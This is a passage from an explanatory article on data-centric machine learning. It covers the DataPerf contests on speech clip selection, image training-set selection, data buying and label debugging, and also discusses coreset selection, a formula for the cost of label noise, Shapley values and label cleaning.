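The clips come from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus, a crowdsourced collection of more than 340,000 spoken words in 50 languages. The English pool has 3,932 clips labelled with one of the five target words, plus 10,000 clips of 100 other words. Portuguese has 2,474 target clips and Indonesian has 685.

There are about 10^78 ways to pick 25 clips from the English pool, so a program can try only a tiny share of them. Mazumder and colleagues tested two ways of narrowing the search.

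Nested cross-fold selection tests whole sets of clips. An outer loop picks a subset of the target-word clips, and an inner loop pairs it with different subsets of the clips of other words. The program trains the model on each pairing, scores it on clips left out of training, and returns the set with the best score. But the left-out clips come from the same noisy pool, so a set can get the best score by luck, and a badly cut clip can be selected as part of a set that scored well.

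Cleanlab's method checks the clips one at a time:

1. Divide the pool into, say, five parts.
2. Train a classifier on four of them. For every clip in the remaining part, let the classifier estimate the probability of each possible label.
3. Repeat until every clip has estimates from a classifier that did not train on it. These are its out-of-sample predicted probabilities.
4. Discard the clips whose estimates fit their labels badly, and choose from the rest.

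Suppose a classifier gives a clip labeled "restaurant" a probability of only 0.03 for that word. The software may have cut the clip in the wrong place, the label may be wrong, or the speaker's pronunciation may be unusual. In each case, the clip is a poor choice for one of the 25 places in the training set. The probability has to come from a classifier that wasn't trained on that clip, because a classifier with 1,024 features can fit almost any label it trains on, including a wrong one.

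The macro F1 scores are averages over ten runs:

| Language | Clips chosen | Nested cross-fold | Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| English | 60 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Portuguese | 25 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese | 60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Indonesian | 25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Indonesian | 60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

In English, Cleanlab's method scored higher with 25 clips (0.49) than cross-fold selection did with 60 (0.41), so cross-fold selection would need more than 60 clips to match it. With only two points on the curve, it is hard to estimate how many more. If the cross-fold score keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of clips, it reaches 0.49 at about 130 clips. If the gap between the score and its eventual maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of clips, it reaches 0.49 at about 230.

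Cleanlab's advantage in number of clips was much smaller in the other two languages. In Portuguese, its score of 0.47 with 25 clips lies halfway between the two cross-fold scores, so cross-fold selection would need about 40 clips to match it. In Indonesian, cross-fold selection would need about 29, hardly more than the 25 Cleanlab used.

One possible reason is the size of the pool. At 25 clips, Cleanlab's lead was 0.17 in English, 0.05 in Portuguese and 0.01 in Indonesian, and the number of target clips falls in the same order. A larger pool leaves more good clips after the bad ones are removed, and it gives the classifiers more data for estimating the probabilities. Three languages are too few to establish this, and their target words also differ. If pool size is the reason, selection helps least in languages with few recordings, the ones the task was meant to serve.

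Mazumder and colleagues give no error bars. With only about four clips per answer, swapping one clip could change a score noticeably, and the Indonesian lead of 0.01 may be just noise and rounding. The English lead at 25 clips is much harder to attribute to chance. Oddly, Cleanlab's English score did not improve with 35 more clips.

All the scores are low, partly because the test has so many clips of other words. The English test set has 85 clips of "episode" and 30,000 clips of non-target words. If the model finds all 85 but also labels 1% of the other clips "episode", it makes 300 false alarms, and its F1 score for that word is only 0.36. The few "unknown" clips in a training set of 25 therefore matter a lot, because the model has to learn from them what hundreds of other words have in common.

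MLCommons reported one figure for each method, 46.76 for Cleanlab's winning entry and 42.23 for the cross-fold baseline. Cleanlab's six scores in the table average 0.47, which matches MLCommons' figure. The six cross-fold scores average 0.41, slightly below MLCommons' figure, so the contest baseline may come from a different run.

The biggest gap in the results is the lack of a score for randomly chosen clips. Cross-fold selection is itself a search for good clips, so the exchange rates above compare one selection method with another. Finding the equivalent sample size of selection would require a comparison with ordinary examples.

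### Farthest point sampling

In the image contest, entrants built a training set for each of three yes-or-no classifiers, one for cupcakes, one for hawks and one for sushi. They chose the images from part of Open Images, a very large public collection labelled by both people and software. The organisers supplied some images of each object, which entrants used to search for more. A training set also needs negative examples, which are images without the object, and Paolo Climaco's winning entry differed most from the others in how it chose these.

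Climaco used farthest point sampling. The distance between two images here is the straight-line distance between their embeddings: subtract one list of numbers from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The procedure is then:

1. Start with one image.
2. For every other image in the pool, find the distance to the nearest image already chosen.
3. Add the image for which this distance is largest.
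4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is full.

Suppose each image has a single feature, and the pool holds six images with the values 0, 1, 2, 9, 10 and 20. Starting from 0, the method adds 20, the farthest value. It then adds 10, which is 10 away from its nearest chosen neighbour, farther than any other remaining image. With 0, 10 and 20 chosen, no image in the pool is more than 2 away from a chosen one. A random draw could have produced 0, 1 and 2, which would leave the image at 20 18 away from its nearest chosen neighbour.

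The largest such distance is called the fill distance, and farthest point sampling tries to make it small. *On Minimizing the Training Set Fill Distance in Machine Learning Regression* gives a theoretical reason to do this when the model predicts a number, deriving an upper limit on the largest expected error that rises linearly with the fill distance. Neither the method nor the fill distance involves labels, so a team can choose its examples first and pay to label only those.

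A limit on the largest error is a poor guide to the average error, however. The images farthest from everything else are often outliers, such as corrupted files or photographs of things the classifier will never be asked about, and each one takes the place of a more typical image. *Density-Aware Farthest Point Sampling* (Climaco and Garcke, 2026) presents a version that also accounts for how crowded each region of the pool is. In tests with two models on three datasets, it had a significantly lower average error than other sampling strategies.

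The original method probably works well for negative examples. "Not a cupcake" covers everything from trucks to trees, so a varied set is useful, and even a very unusual image is almost certainly not a cupcake. But the most unusual images labelled "cupcake" would include many with wrong labels.

Second place went to Danilo Brajovic of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, who trained several models on part of the data, used them to sort the remaining images into positives and negatives, and built training sets from the best model's results. Third place went to Steve Mussmann of the University of Washington, who used what MLCommons calls modified uncertainty sampling. Mussmann trained a classifier on the noisy Open Images labels, used it to sort the images into positives and negatives, and drew the training set at random from both groups.

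| Method | Cupcake | Hawk | Sushi | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest point sampling | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Pseudo-label generation (Brajovic) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Modified uncertainty sampling (Mussmann) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Mazumder and colleagues present these as three baselines, but the methods and scores match the top three entries in the contest, which MLCommons lists as 81.00, 78.98 and 78.06. The paper therefore has no independent baseline for judging the winners. Mussmann's entry comes closest to one, since its last step is a random draw. Climaco's careful selection beat it by 0.03, which is small compared with the 0.12 gap between cupcakes and hawks for the same method. Converting that 0.03 into a number of images would require scores at several set sizes.

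### Buying data on a budget

Only the buying contest put a price on examples. *Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2023) describes its simulated markets. In each market, 20 sellers each offer a dataset for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Each example is an embedding of 768 numbers with a label. All the data comes from one large pool with 21 categories of text, but the mix of categories and the accuracy of the labels differ between sellers. A complete dataset costs $100 whatever its size, and part of one costs proportionally less. The buyer has $150.

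Besides the prices, the buyer sees five examples from each seller and two kinds of summary statistics before paying. One describes how each feature's values are spread out. The other is the correlation between each feature and the label, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive if high values of the feature tend to go with positive opinions. Chen and colleagues based this limited preview on conversations with data providers, who do not want to reveal much because a dataset can lose its value once buyers have seen it. The buyer also has its own small labelled dataset, which serves as the test.

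An entry's score is 98% of its accuracy plus 2% of the share of the budget it leaves unspent. A plan that spends $100, leaves a third of the budget unspent and reaches 77% accuracy gets 0.98 × 77 + 0.02 × 33.3, or about 76.1. Chen and colleagues scored all the strategies in all five markets, and the averages below are calculated from their results.

| Strategy | Average score | Lowest score in a market | Highest score in a market |
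|---|---|---|---|
| Spend $7.50 with each of the 20 sellers | 73.96 | 73.44 | 74.41 |
| Buy everything from one seller picked at random | 71.2 | 32.37 | 78.36 |
| Drop the 20% of sellers least like the buyer, split the money among the rest | 74.96 | 74.38 | 75.56 |
| Drop 80% of the sellers in the same way | 73.44 | 71.05 | 75.07 |
| Buy from the two sellers that best match the buyer's model | 75.57 | 73.45 | 77.11 |
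| Buy everything from seller 20 | 76.45 | 74.48 | 78.06 |
| Buy everything from the best seller in each market, known afterwards | 77.94 | 77.63 | 78.36 |

MLCommons declared two winners. Hanrui Lyu and Yifan Sun of Columbia University reached 76.45%, and Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech reached 76.17%. The Columbia team, which found its seller through repeated submissions, apparently bought seller 20's whole dataset in every market. Its score is exactly the average for that strategy.

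The Columbia team's 76.45% is not on the same scale as the 75.1% average that the DataPerf paper reports for buying evenly from all sellers, so the 1.3-point gap between them does not measure the team's lead. MLCommons calls 76.45% an accuracy, but it includes a bonus for unspent money. Buying evenly earns no bonus, so Chen and colleagues' score of 73.96 for that strategy corresponds to an accuracy of about 75.5%, close to the DataPerf paper's 75.1%. The results for individual markets differ, however, so the two papers probably report separate runs. Within Chen and colleagues' results, seller 20 beats buying evenly by 2.5 points of score, or about 1.9 points of accuracy.

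That extra accuracy also cost less, $100 instead of $150. In this market, better data could beat more data for a buyer who already knew which seller had it. A buyer who picked one seller at random would on average have done worse than one who bought a little from every seller. The worst purchase, from seller 3 in the fourth market, scored only 32.37. Only nine of the 20 sellers did better on average than buying evenly.

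Most of the strategies therefore tried to judge the sellers from the summary statistics. One of them trains a model on the buyer's own data, which gives a weight for each of the 768 features, and compares these weights with each seller's 768 correlations. If a feature goes with positive opinions in the buyer's data, it should do so in a good seller's data too. Wrong labels weaken or reverse the correlations, and texts of a very different kind change them. The strategy buys everything from the best-matching seller and spends the remaining $50 on the runner-up, skipping sellers that charge more per example. It averaged 75.57, 1.6 points better than buying evenly, without any trial purchases.

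Chen and colleagues found that this kind of comparison picks out bad sellers effectively but can't rank the good ones. Results from strategies that drop sellers support this. These strategies compare the sellers' correlations with those in the buyer's data instead of with a model's weights. Compared with buying evenly, dropping the worst 20% of sellers gains a point, dropping 40% gains about the same, and dropping 80% loses half a point. The summary statistics mostly protect the buyer against terrible data, and even that protection can fail. A variant that measured the distance between weights and correlations, instead of how well they lined up, chose seller 3 as the best in the first market and scored about 47 there.

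Even a buyer who knew the best single seller in each market and bought only from that seller would average only 77.94, about four points more than by spreading the money evenly, although a mixture of sellers might do better. No strategy was best in every market. *Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, notes that all of them need little computing, so a buyer could try several.

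MLCommons describes Kang's entry as using distribution matching with dimension reduction. Chen and colleagues describe one strategy of this type. It trains a model on the buyer's data, removes the feature with the least influence, retrains, and repeats until only a few features remain. It then compares the sellers on those features alone. This strategy averages 75.25 and Kang's final entry averages 76.17, so the entry must have differed in some way. Kang and co-workers also published a method that year based on optimal transport, a mathematical measure of how much work it takes to turn one collection of data into another. Chen and colleagues cite that method as an example of research that assumes sellers will share a significant number of examples. Five examples per seller are few for such a method, which may be why the strategies Chen and colleagues describe use the published correlations.

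### Selection against random choice

A coreset is a small training set chosen to stand in for a large one. Researchers have been proposing ways to choose coresets for decades, but random choice remains a strong competitor. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) explains that this is mainly because large datasets contain so many similar examples that a random sample covers much of what the full dataset does. Random choice also takes almost no computation and does not favour any class. According to the survey, however, it ignores how difficult the examples are and how they are distributed, which starts to hurt results when the sample is below about 10% of the data.

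Guo, Zhao and Bai (2022), in *DeepCore*, tested this by running more than a dozen selection methods under the same conditions. Each method ranked the images using a network trained briefly on the whole dataset, and a new network was then trained from scratch on the chosen images. A network trained on all of ImageNet was 69.5% accurate. The table compares random choice with two other methods, forgetting and farthest point sampling (called k-center greedy in *DeepCore*). Forgetting keeps the images that the network most often gets wrong after getting them right earlier in training. The "worth" columns, calculated from the random-choice results, give the share of ImageNet that would reach the same accuracy if chosen at random.

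| Share of ImageNet kept | Random | Forgetting | Worth a random | Farthest point | Worth a random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 47.6% | 8% | 27.4% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 55.1% | 13% | 44.8% | 7% |
| 30% | 64.1% | 62.5% | 26% | 62.1% | 25% |

Small sets chosen by forgetting did about as well as random sets 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. At 30% of the data, none of the methods beat random choice, and forgetting did worse. Farthest point sampling did worse than random choice at every size, although it won the DataPerf image contest under very different conditions. Climaco used it to choose only the negative examples, with ready-made embeddings and a small classifier, whereas Guo and colleagues used it for every category and trained a whole network on the chosen examples.

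Success on one dataset was also a poor guide to success on another. A method called GraNd selects the images that would change the network's weights most early in training. With 1% of ImageNet it had the best score, 18.1%, twice that of random choice. With 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten categories, it had the worst, 52.7% against 75.7% for random choice. Results also depended heavily on a method's settings, which random choice does not have. With 10% of CIFAR-10, the forgetting method reached 72.6% when Guo and colleagues counted mistakes over two passes through the data, and 42.0% when they counted over 200.

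Two later papers report the same weakness in very small sets. Zheng, Liu and colleagues, in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, found that the leading methods of the time, which keep the most "important" images, did well when they discarded little data but worse than random choice when they discarded most of it. *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* reports a similar problem with many selection methods, and adds that the computing they need before training can cancel the time they save. The weakness is probably due to the fact that images ranked as important tend to be difficult or odd, so a small set full of them, unlike a large set, has too few ordinary examples of each category.

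This is consistent with the survey's warning about random choice. Selection methods differ most from random sampling, for better or worse, when the training set is tiny. DataPerf's speech task is in this range, since contestants discard at least 97% of the pool in every language, so its lack of a random baseline matters.

Newer methods have done better. *Rethinking Coreset Selection* (Mohanty, Vattivella and Mopuri, 2026) tested eleven methods on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 categories. With 10% of the images, CCS and D2 pruning reached 55.0% and 56.8% accuracy, but they used a different training schedule from the other nine, and the results include no score for random choice with ordinary labels under that schedule. The strongest of the other nine at 10% was DUAL, which combines the difficulty of an image with the network's uncertainty about it. It reached 53.4%, while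 random choice reached 41.0% with 10% of the images and 52.8% with 20%, so DUAL did slightly better than random choice with twice the data. At 1%, its lead was much smaller, 15.1% against 12.8%.

Mohanty and colleagues then replaced the ordinary labels, which name one category, with soft labels, which give a probability for every category, such as 0.7 for "wolf", 0.2 for "fox" and small amounts for the rest. The soft labels came from a "teacher", a network already trained on the full dataset. NFG, in the table below, is an earlier method from the same group. It picks images whose effect on the network's weights resembles that of many other images.

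| Choice of images | 1%, ordinary labels | 1%, soft labels | 10%, ordinary labels | 10%, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.8% | 36.1% | 41.0% | 58.5% |
| NFG | 19.0% | 26.3% | 46.5% | 58.5% |
| DUAL | 15.1% | 20.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% |

At 10%, soft labels added 17.5 points to random choice, more than DUAL's selection gained over random choice with ordinary labels. At 1%, random choice with soft labels beat all nine methods that shared its training schedule. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that random choice with soft labels does as well as selection methods or better, and that future work should have to beat it. That conclusion is a little too strong for some of their results. At 10%, DUAL kept a lead of 3.5 points even with soft labels, and at 20% the CLD method led random choice by 7 points, 66.2% to 59.2%.

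A teacher also doesn't help someone who can't get more labels. The teacher was trained on all 50,000 labelled images, so a network trained on its soft labels benefits indirectly from the images that selection left out. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that selection still matters where a teacher is unavailable or too expensive. A team with 60 labelled clips and no larger labelled collection is in that position.

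Selection helps more when labels are noisy. Mohanty and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of CIFAR-100 whose labels include human annotators' mistakes. With 10% of the images and ordinary labels, NFG's lead over random choice grew from 5.5 points on the original dataset to 11.2 on the noisy version. A random sample contains wrong labels at about the same rate as the pool, whereas a good method can avoid some of them. This fits the speech results, where Cleanlab's method simply removed suspicious clips.

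If labels are the main cost, a method that needs labels to choose examples saves little. *Zero-Shot Coreset Selection via Iterative Subspace Sampling* (Griffin, Marks and Corso, 2026) presents ZCore, which chooses images before anyone labels them. A model trained on the 10% of ImageNet that ZCore chose reached 53.99% accuracy, higher than with earlier methods that use labels, and 1.15 million images did not need labeling. Random choice needs no labels either, and a random 10% gave 52.1% in separate experiments by Guo and colleagues. ZCore's advantage over random choice is therefore uncertain unless both are tested with the same network and training.

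DCVLR, a more recent contest held at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, suggests that choosing well is still difficult. Teams chose at most 10,000 examples to teach a model to reason about images. They could use any data, but they did not know which model the organisers would train and could submit only three datasets each, which made it harder to win by repeated guessing than in DataPerf's buying contest. The winning team, from the University of Hawaii at Manoa, scored 46.12%, against 38.83% for the organisers' baseline. Of the other seven teams, two beat the baseline by about three points, one tied it, and four fell below it, the lowest with 20.52%. The leaderboard has no description of how the organisers built the baseline, so it is not possible to convert the winner's lead of 7.3 points into a number of extra examples.

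## Correcting wrong labels

Selection methods deal with a wrong label by leaving the example out. A team can instead correct the label, but someone has to take the time to look at the example again. Whether that time would be better spent labelling new examples depends on how much damage the wrong labels do. For one simple kind of error, a formula gives an answer.

### Label noise as lost examples

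Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and a share α of the training labels, chosen at random, has been flipped. Take a single feature that is also +1 or −1. The average product of feature and label over all examples measures how strongly the two are related. If they agree in 60% of examples, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

A flipped label reverses the sign of its product, so the average shrinks to (1 − 2α) × 0.2. With α at 12%, it drops from 0.2 to 0.152. The scatter hardly changes, because every product is still +1 or −1, and the average of n such numbers is off by about 1/√n. Noise therefore weakens the signal by a factor of 1 − 2α and leaves the scatter alone. Since the scatter shrinks with the square root of n, n noisy examples give as clear a signal as m clean ones when

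m = (1 − 2α)² × n

| Share of labels wrong | 1,000 examples are worth | Noisy examples needed to replace one clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 clean ones | 1.2 |
| 12% | 578 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 360 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 160 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 40 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Randomly flipped labels raise the a/n^b part of the learning curve but not the floor. If 70% of the images with certain features show a hawk, then after 12% of labels flip, about 65% of them are still labeled "hawk". The best answer for those images is still "hawk", and a model with enough data will learn it.

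*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained neural networks on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, with random labels mixed into each collection. The networks improved with more data at every noise level, and with enough data they reached similar results. The number of correct labels they needed rose slightly more than in proportion to the ratio of random to correct labels, which is almost what the formula predicts. With two classes, 1,000 correct labels mixed with 1,000 random ones make 2,000 examples, a quarter of them wrong, and these are as useful as 500 clean examples. A team that can't tell the random labels from the correct ones therefore needs twice as many correct labels as it would without the random ones.

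*Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) tested whether more images can make up for noisier labels. The researchers replaced part of CIFAR-10's clean training set with a larger number of images from Tiny Images, whose labels are noisier. Adding ten noisy images for each clean one removed raised test accuracy, even though it also raised the share of wrong labels. By the two-class formula, ten noisy examples are more useful than one clean one as long as fewer than 34% of the noisy labels are wrong. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so that figure is only a rough guide.

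### Cleaning 500 examples or collecting more

Andrew Ng has used a similar comparison to argue for clean labels. Towards Data Science's *What is MLOps and Why We Should Care* describes a chart from one of Ng's talks, in which a team with 500 examples can reach an accuracy of 0.6 either by making the labels consistent or by tripling the dataset. In another version of the claim, 12% of the 500 labels are wrong, and cleaning them helps about as much as collecting another 500 examples.

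By the formula, collecting more examples is slightly better than cleaning at 12% noise. The doubled set of 1,000 noisy examples is equivalent to 578 clean ones, compared with 500 in the cleaned set. About 866 noisy examples would be enough to match the cleaned set. At 21% noise, matching it would take three times the original number of examples.

But the formula assumes that the feature predicts the label only weakly, as in the 60% case above. When features predict the correct label well, clean examples have little scatter, and flipped labels add a lot. The table repeats the calculation for 12% noise, using the exact scatter instead of 1/√n.

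| How often the feature agrees with the correct label | Noisy examples needed to replace one clean one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 |

Both versions of Ng's claim can be right at the same noise level. Doubling the dataset matches cleaning the labels when the classes overlap a lot, and tripling it does when the features nearly determine the label. Defect inspection with sharp photographs is probably closer to the second case.

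In a talk summarised by Photonics Media (2022), Ng made the much bolder claim that 50 good images can be as effective as 500 bad ones for detecting manufacturing defects. If "bad" means randomly mislabelled, this holds under the simple formula only when at least a third of the labels are wrong. At 12% noise, it would hold if the feature agreed with the correct label about 98% of the time. Bad images may also be blurred or badly lit, which the formula doesn't cover.

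Once a team has corrected the 60 wrong labels among the 500, further checking gains nothing, whereas the team can keep collecting data for as long as it has money and objects to photograph. But cleaning needs no new objects. A factory with only 30 images of a rare defect may have to wait months for the next 30, while rechecking the existing labels takes an afternoon.

### Errors that more data does not remove

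The formula depends on the errors being random. *2.2 Cleaning up incorrectly labeled data*, a set of student notes on Ng's course, gives the usual advice to leave reasonably random errors in the training set alone, because deep learning tolerates them, but to be more careful with systematic ones.

If annotators label every photograph of a hawk in flight as "not a hawk", a model trained on more of these photographs becomes more certain of the wrong answer. If 2% of the images the model sees in use show flying hawks, its error floor rises by about two percentage points, and only correcting the labels will lower it. Repeated errors like these probably explain why adding 500 million machine-labelled words made Banko and Brill's "then" and "than" classifier worse, since a program tends to repeat its own mistakes.

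Labeling errors that affect only one class also raise the error floor. If annotators miss 30% of the hawks but never mistake another bird for one, only 42% of the images that have a 60% chance of showing a hawk will be labeled "hawk". A well-trained model will therefore predict "not a hawk" for these images when it should predict "hawk".

Disagreements can also be concentrated in borderline cases, as with the inspectors who each have their own idea of how long a scratch has to be to count. In such cases, Ng's comparison of 1/n with 1/√n implies that the advantage of consistent labels, measured as a multiple of the data, grows with every example added.

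The formula only holds for learning methods that average over many examples. A classifier that instead copies the label of the single most similar training example will copy a wrong label 12% of the time if 12% of the labels are wrong, however large the dataset.

### DataPerf's debugging task

Checking every label is expensive, and if 12% are wrong, 88% of the checks change nothing. DataPerf's label-correction task measures how well a program chooses which labels a person should check first.

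The images come from Open Images, and each one either shows a certain object or doesn't. Mazumder and colleagues added noise to labels that people had verified by flipping some at random and replacing others with labels made by software, which are more likely to contain systematic errors. Contestants also receive a validation set with correct labels, which can help them rank the training examples by how much harm each one does.

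The organisers correct the labels in the order each contestant proposes and retrain the model, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The score is the share of labels they check before the model reaches 95% of its accuracy with clean labels, so lower is better.

| Order of checking | Share checked before reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| The order of the file | 53.50% |
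| Random | 51.75% |
| DataScope | 15.54% |
| Akridata (winner) | 11.58% |

In a training set of 1,000 images, a reviewer would have to check about 518 labels in random order, 155 in DataScope's order and 116 in Akridata's. Unlike the speech task, this task has a random baseline, so the results show directly that a good order saves about three-quarters of the checking.

Akridata's code is not public, but MLCommons outlines the approach. The team looked for imbalances in the dataset and for misclassified examples, studied the limits of the model, and revised its ranking in several rounds. It also used a weighted version of the Shapley value, the measure DataScope is based on.

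### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are training examples and the winnings are the model's accuracy on the validation set. An example's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from adding it to the training set, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time.

This example has three training images, A, B and C, and one validation image that shows sushi. The model gives the validation image the label of the most similar training image. A is the most similar and also shows sushi, but it is mislabelled "not sushi". B is the next most similar and C the least, and both are correctly labelled "sushi". Accuracy is 1 if the model labels the validation image correctly and 0 if it doesn't or has no training images. The table shows how accuracy changes as each image is added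 to the training set.

| Order of joining | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A's changes add up to −4 over six orders, so its Shapley value is −2/3. B and C each have a value of +1/3. A program that ranks images from lowest value to highest would send A to be checked first.

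A simpler measure is the change in accuracy when one example is removed from the full set. Here it would also pick out A, but it would give B and C a value of zero, because the model copies A's label whenever A is in the set. The Shapley value also takes into account the smaller sets without A, in which B or C gives the model the right answer.

The difficulty is the number of possible training sets. Three examples give eight sets, counting the empty one, and each extra example doubles the number. Fifty examples give about 10^15, and a computer that trained and tested a thousand models a second would need roughly 36,000 years to try them all.

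DataScope avoids this by calculating the values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stands in for the real model. For such a classifier, the average over all orders reduces to a short calculation. In the version that copies the single most similar example, it goes as follows:

1. Sort the n training examples by their similarity to a validation example. Give each a mark of 1 if its label matches the validation label and 0 if it does not.
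2. The least similar example gets its mark divided by n.
3. Move towards the most similar. The example in position i gets the value of the example just after it, plus the difference between their two marks divided by i.
4. Repeat for every validation example and average the results.

For the sushi images, C gets 1/3, B gets 1/3 + 0/2 = 1/3, and A gets 1/3 − 1/1 = −2/3, the same values as before. The program gets these values by sorting a list, without training any models. DataScope also accounts for data preparation before training, which may turn one original record into several examples or none.

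The shortcut checks each label against the labels of similar images, so it relies on good features, meaning an embedding that places images of the same thing close together. It also assumes that what harms a nearest-neighbour classifier harms XGBoost, which seems to have been true enough here, judging by the score of 15.54%. Ce Zhang of ETH Zurich, one of the organisers, helped to develop both DataScope and the task.

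### What the 95% threshold hides

A model with 95% of the clean-data accuracy can make many more mistakes than one trained on clean data. If clean labels give 90% accuracy, the threshold is 85.5%, and a model at the threshold gets 14.5% of answers wrong instead of 10%. A team that needs the last few points of accuracy may have to check far more than 11.58% of its labels, and the method that reaches 95% fastest might not be the fastest to reach 99%.

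The score also counts labels checked, not errors found, and Mazumder and colleagues do not report what share of the labels was wrong, which determines how much room for improvement is left. Checking 51.75% of the labels at random corrects about 51.75% of the errors. A perfect order, with every error first, would correct as many after checking about 10% of the labels if a fifth were wrong, or under 3% if a twentieth were wrong. Akridata's 11.58% would be close to the best possible in the first case.

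The score also leaves out some of the work and errors involved in correcting labels in practice. The methods can use a validation set whose labels are all correct, and someone had to check those labels. In the contest, a check always produces the verified label, but real inspectors make mistakes, especially on the ambiguous images that a good ranking puts at the top.

### Splitting a labelling budget

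The debugging task keeps the number of examples fixed, so it cannot show whether the money for checking labels would be better spent on new examples. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) studies that choice for text. In its main experiments, the researchers labelled 10,000 examples and chose 1,000 of them for relabelling. They also tried other splits, such as 8,000 examples with 2,000 relabelled. Both of these splits use 12,000 annotations if each correction takes two.

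Relabelling is better than labelling new examples only when a program can find the errors, and the (1 − 2α)² formula gives an idea of how well it must choose. With 12% of labels wrong, 12,000 examples labelled once are worth 6,931 clean ones. If the team instead labels 10,000 and relabels 1,000 of them at random, it corrects about 120 errors, and the set is worth only 6,147. To match the 12,000 examples labelled once, about 36% of the relabelled examples must have been wrong, three times the rate in the whole set. If 60% were wrong, the set would be worth 7,744.

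Large Loss, one of the better methods in *Clean or Annotate*, picks the examples whose labels disagree most with a trained model's predictions. In sentiment data, it consistently found neutral texts that annotators had labelled "mixed".

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) measured accuracy before and after relabelling. In two of the rows below, the network had first learned features from unlabelled images (self-supervised pre-training).

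| Network that chose the labels to check | Network trained on the data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Pre-trained | Plain | 64.1% | 70.9% |
| Pre-trained | Pre-trained | 78.7% | 80.3% |

Better features made wrong labels easier to find, so cleaning improved the plain network by 6.8 points instead of 4.3. Using those features in the network itself added 14.6 points before anyone corrected a label, and cleaning then added only 1.6 more. The benefits of cleaning and better features partly overlapped, and in this experiment the features helped more. Co-teaching, a training method designed to tolerate noise, was a weaker substitute, reaching 66.5% without cleaning and 68.8% with it.

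When a new label conflicts with the model's prediction, the new label may be right and an older one in the training set wrong. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) therefore presents a method that shows the user both the new example and the older one that contributed most to the conflict, and lets the user relabel either. This method corrected between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives, one of which asked only about the new example, and gave better F1 scores.

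*Help the machine to help you* (2025) applies the same idea, known as skeptical learning, to data about people's own lives, and argues that users should control the cleaning. It notes that cost and logistics often make large-scale data collection infeasible, but a small project can still improve the quality of its data.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A few wrong labels in a training set do little harm. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In a training set, random errors at that rate would have about the same effect as losing 13% of the examples. On a learning curve with b = 0.3 and no floor, that would raise the error by only about 4%. This agrees with earlier research, mentioned in DeepLearning.AI's *Labeling errors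 everywhere*, in which a small percentage of wrong training labels did not hurt deep learning.

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured error, and they account for a larger share of it as the model improves. The student notes on Ng's course describe a cat classifier with an error of 10%, of which 0.6 percentage points come from wrong labels. Fixing those labels is hardly worth the trouble at that stage, but if the model improved to an error of 2%, the same 0.6 points would be 30% of the total.

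Inconsistent test labels can inflate a system's score. In *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng's letter on small datasets, transcribers write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time, so two transcribers agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A system that always writes "um" agrees with the labels 70% of the time, which beats human performance even though the system transcribes speech no better.

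Wrong test labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, the image network ResNet-18 outperforms the larger ResNet-50 if the share of test images with originally wrong labels rises by just 6%. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 after a 5% rise. The likely reason is that a larger network can learn systematic mistakes in its training labels and repeat them on the test, where labels with the same mistakes count them as correct.

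## Learned features and the number of labels they save

In the image-relabelling experiment above, starting from features learned on unlabelled images helped more than correcting the labels did. Many developers now get such features from a network that another team has trained on a very large dataset. They use the network to turn their own examples into embeddings, then train a small classifier on those. These networks, often called foundation models, exist for photographs, text, heart traces and payment records, and tabular foundation models apply a similar idea to tables. They can cut the number of labels a new task needs by a factor of two, ten or more, depending on the task and on how many labels the developer already has.

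### DataPerf's keyword extractor

In *Few-Shot Keyword Spotting in Any Language*, Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2021) describe the network that produces the embeddings in DataPerf's speech task. They wanted a volunteer to be able to get a working recogniser for a word by recording it five times, in a language with no other speech data.

1. Software cut 1.4 million one-second clips of 760 common words out of crowdsourced recordings in nine languages, using the transcripts to find each word.
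2. The researchers trained a network with about 11 million weights to tell which of the 760 words a clip contained. It was right for about 80% of the clips held back from training.
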